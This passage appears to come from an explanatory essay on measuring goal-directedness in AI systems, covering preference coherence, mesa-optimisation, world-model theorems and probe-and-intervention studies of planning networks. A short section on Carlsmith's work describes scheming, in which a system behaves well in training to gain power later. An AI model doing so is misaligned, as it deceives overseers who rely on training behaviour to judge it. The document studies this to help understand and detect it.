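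A robot with cyclic preferences over the dock's three bays may still give the same answer each time we repeat a question. A second robot has coherent preferences, always ranking the bays in the same order, but its wheels slip at random. Half of its deliveries fail, and the failures are inconsistent.

The two measures also use different kinds of question. Error-incoherence can only be measured on questions with a correct answer, which a choice between a kayak and a horse doesn't have. The tasks can also differ in length, since a model can state a preference with one letter but may need hundreds of steps to repair a program. The findings agree where the conditions are most alike. On easy questions with short reasoning, larger models became more consistent by Hägele and colleagues' measure too.

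Preference coherence also requires more than an absence of cycles. Graham and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ajayi and others, who improved one option by adding more of what made it attractive. A model that preferred the original should also prefer the improved version, but models at every level of capability often did not.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Neither measure shows how a system's goals are organised inside it. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness from messy goal-directedness. In the clean case, the goal is separate from the abilities that serve it, such as planning and knowledge of the world, so training could replace the goal and leave the system just as good at pursuing the new one. In the messy case, the behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb, and the goals are hard to separate from the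 abilities.

Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also grab a cookie as we pass the jar without deciding to. He expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be partly messy too. General planning helps in unfamiliar situations, but rules of thumb are often faster and better in familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts may beat a colleague who reasons through every trade, but do badly trading cryptocurrencies.

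Clean goal-directedness is closer to the traditional picture of AI risk. A cleanly goal-directed system with the wrong goal could behave well in training because it calculated that doing so would help it gain power later, and then suddenly stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks such scheming probably requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, since the good behaviour must depend on that calculation.

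A messy system might find it harder to perform well while hiding a goal. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He would probably do the work less well than someone who enjoyed it, because his compassion affects how he works as well as what he wants. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed in the same way, a hidden goal might lower its performance, and training could select against that goal.

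But messy systems can still be dangerous. People are messy, and they seek power and deceive one another. A messy system's stated goal may also be a worse guide to what it will do in a new situation, because different impulses may determine its behaviour there.

We would not learn which kind of system we have by repeating the same test. Someone who takes a cookie every time they pass the jar can be just as consistent as someone who has planned to eat one each day. If we move the jar to another room, the first person may forget about cookies, while the second will look for them.

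## Can the inside of a network show whether it has a goal?

Some researchers examine the network itself, because repeating a test of behaviour doesn't show how a system's goals are organised inside it. This could help distinguish, for example, between two imaginary warehouse robots that carry parcels to a dock. The planning robot searches a map for a route each time, while the table robot has a stored route for every layout its engineers have tried. If the dock can be in any of 20 places and each of 10 doors can be open or locked, there are 20 × 2^10 = 20,480 layouts, and the robots may behave identically in all of them. But if a new wall blocks a route, the planning robot will search again, while the table robot will replay the route that no longer works. Someone who could read the robots' programs could predict this difference before the wall was built.

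### Mesa-optimisation

Training may find weights that carry out a search nobody programmed into the network. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that searches internally for plans or outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. This learned search is called mesa-optimisation, and its objective can differ from the reward.

It is an open question when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, meaning parts inside the system that work as a goal, a model of the world and a search for plans. The behaviour doesn't always imply the structure, because a large enough table of stored responses could copy any agent exactly. But tables grow quickly, and with 30 doors instead of 10, the table robot would need over 21 billion routes. A network that handles so many layouts but is too small to store a route for each must be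 using some pattern they share. It still may not be planning, since a robot that keeps following the left-hand wall can get through many different mazes without a map or a search.

### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about one part of this structure. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another, and show that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one. Their main assumptions are:

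- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

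Under these assumptions, we can estimate the probabilities just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. If the true probability of some transition is P, the estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on what will happen. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of pushes, and we give a robot two ways to succeed. It can move left first and then succeed if the door opens on at most 7 of 10 pushes, or move right first and then succeed if the door opens on more than 7. The second outcome is more likely, at 68%, so a competent robot moves right. If we raise the limit to 8, "at most 8" becomes more likely, at 62%, so the robot moves left. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on about 8 pushes in 10. The robot could not choose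 well at every limit unless its policy reflected this probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and the models improved as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of subgoals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only have to bring about the right state on their next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the probabilities.

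*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although the model we can extract from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

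An agent's world model doesn't show what its goal is. A robot that takes parcels to the dock and one that keeps them away from it could both use the same map. In the theorem, we give the agent its goal, so the theorem shows what an agent must know to achieve many goals, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, while Richens and colleagues infer the world model from a policy and its goals.

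The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The proof uses only the agent's policy, so it would also apply to an enormous table of stored responses that did well on all the goals. Such a table contains a world model only in the sense that we could work one out from it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. To find out whether a network plans, we have to look at its calculations.

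### Finding information and showing that it is used

Researchers often begin with a probe, which predicts some fact from a network's activations (the numbers the network calculates as it runs), as Mazeika and colleagues' probes did for utilities. If a probe can predict the dock's position from the robot's activations, the robot may be using that information to steer, or it may carry the information without using it, as it might with the colour of the floor. The probe may also have learned to work out the dock's position itself from other information, such as the camera image. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the image alone and seeing whether it does as well.

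Changing the activations can show whether the network uses the information. The engineers could leave the dock at the west wall but change the activations to the pattern that normally occurs when the dock is at the east wall. If the robot drives east, those activations affect where it goes. The engineers should also try a random change of the same size, because almost any large disturbance might send the robot somewhere new.

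### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so pushing one box into a corner can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns to play Sokoban very well from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It does better with extra time to calculate before its first move, which suggests that it plans, but a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

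Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes worked much better than similar ones given only the board.

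When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They altered the activations for squares on the short route towards the pattern for "never", and those for the start of the long route towards the pattern for the required direction. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box:

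| Layer of the network changed | Agent's route, using the probe's patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, using the probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and some much more often than others, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. But disruption can't explain most of the effect, especially for boxes in the third layer. In the examples the researchers examined, the plans they decoded after an intervention also followed the long route. These intervention results are much better evidence of planning than the probes alone.

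In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the calculation behind such plans in another DRC network. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, high activations mark the squares of a planned path. Many of these channels stand for a single direction, so a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

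The network builds a path one square at a time. Some weights start the path next to a box or a target, and others extend it. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from only 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, still caused a 41.3% reduction. The researchers also used the account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 ×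 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent choose a different move by changing either the channels they had identified for its own movement or the pattern found by a probe. Changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, and changing the probe's pattern worked 20.7% of the time. They explain that the probe had also relied on channels that were merely correlated with the agent's future moves. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what causes it.

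### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the inside of a network can show whether it has a goal. They say their network shows that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, citing its planning process and numbers in the path channels that behave somewhat like estimates of value. The evidence for an internal search is strong, because the researchers can show which weights the network uses to construct possible paths, abandon bad ones and choose between the rest.

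The evidence that the network represents an objective internally is weaker. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, and the network usually takes short routes, but its path channels don't represent a path's length. It takes short routes because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network take the longer of two routes. From a utility function that penalises each step, we could have predicted the network's ordinary behaviour but not the result of this intervention.

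The evidence is stronger for the goal of getting boxes onto targets, because paths grow from the targets and the network adapts them to each level. But this goal seems to be built into the way the network starts and extends its paths, so we don't need to find a separate objective to explain why it pushes boxes to targets. In Carlsmith's terms, this looks messier than a clean planner whose goal could be replaced without changing its abilities. A more direct test would be to alter the channels that mark the targets and see whether the network pushes boxes to ordinary squares instead.

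### Classifying goal-directedness from activations

A Sokoban network is small, and researchers know in advance what its plans should look like. For larger networks, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness in general. Their definition compares two ways of producing a policy. In one version, the more goal-directed way is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it, and the other way is to choose a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then:

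G(π) = P(π | chosen for a reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

If both ways of choosing a policy are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier assigns an 80% probability that a given policy was chosen for a reward, that policy's score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The first test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies chosen for a reward did this less often. Another clue was how many other states the policy could reach.

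Another version of the score compares sparse rewards, which the system gets in only a few states, with rewards spread over many states, on the reasoning that sparse rewards favour foresight. A robot that earns points only at the dock has to choose many moves for the sake of a distant result, while one that earns points for every metre in the right direction can do well by looking one step ahead.

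Xu and Rivera applied this idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies to predict every piece of text in worked solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one randomly chosen piece per solution, which they called "sparse" training. They then trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which training it had received. On copies trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly rated those trained on one piece per solution as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten pieces and then those trained on every piece.

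The classifier had evidently found a consistent difference, but probably not one in goal-directedness. A robot rewarded only at the dock has to act now for a later result, whereas a language model trained on one random piece of each solution is still predicting text, with less feedback. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect how much feedback a copy received. Even for robots, the label is unreliable, because rewarding a robot only at the dock could also produce one that follows a fixed route. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are truly goal-directed, and that their method is more vulnerable to confounding in larger models.

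Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object that, without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can properly check whether such a classifier has learned the right thing. They add that two systems may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a classifier trained on one might fail on the other. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a probe to identify the task from a network's weights. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

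This conclusion goes too far. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain enough information to identify its task, since we could run the network and see which task it performs. The probe may have failed because many sets of weights do exactly the same thing. For example, if a layer has ten interchangeable units, we can reorder them in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's behaviour. The experiment is a good reason not to expect one simple pattern to mark a goal in every network, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find in a particular network.

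### A language model's picture of the grid

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the model they had tested in grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move. The probe predicted whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Using activations from before the reasoning, it classified about 70% of squares correctly, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. A linear probe was much less accurate.

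Mistaken beliefs can make a goal hard to identify from behaviour, and this rough map can help check for them. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They therefore think a substantial share of the model's failures comes from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure should be compared with how often a random move would count as optimal. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a random move would be right about half the time. In a maze with only one path, it would be right about a quarter of the time, or more often if the decoded map left out walls. The decoded map explained 88.4% of the model's mistakes in fairly open grids, well above that chance rate, but only 37.4% in mazes. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the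 decoded map did. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. The probe predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. But plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning. The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Some of this success might come from decoding only the general direction of the goal. The model's written reasoning seems to shift what its activations encode from the wider grid towards the next move.

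To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues copied activations from one run into another in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They chose 7 × 7 grids where the correct move differed between the two runs. Copying activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the points in the text where the probes had found the map. Copying all the layers at once changed the move, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. In 144 control runs where the correct move was the same in both grids, the model's move didn't change.

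So the single-layer experiments provide no evidence that the model uses the map where the probe found it. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, so that changing one has no effect. The successful interventions are weaker evidence than they might seem, because replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and we already knew that it responds to the grid. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between the model's internal representations and its behaviour as an open problem. Their results also come from grids that the model could see in full. When they hid part of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends.

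### Changing where the goal is, or what it is

None of these interventions on the language model edited its goal. Moving the goal square in the model's activations changes where the model tries to go, but it is still trying to reach the goal square. To edit the goal, the researchers would have to change only the activations, leaving the prompt and the grid alone, and get the model to try to reach something else, such as the useless key. The model should then find its way to the key from different starting points and around new walls, because a single step towards the key would show only that the edit had changed one move.

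Even after a successful edit, we might not know how to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that an agent's goal is partly defined by its environment, so it need not be fully encoded inside the agent. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and these mice may not need to represent the goal explicitly.

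The same problem could arise with a warehouse robot trained with an orange lamp over the dock. Suppose the engineers find activations that mark a place on the robot's map, and when they change the activations to move the mark, the robot drives to the new place. They have found what steers the robot, but the mark could stand for the dock or the lamp. To find out which, they would still have to move the lamp away from the dock and see where the mark goes.
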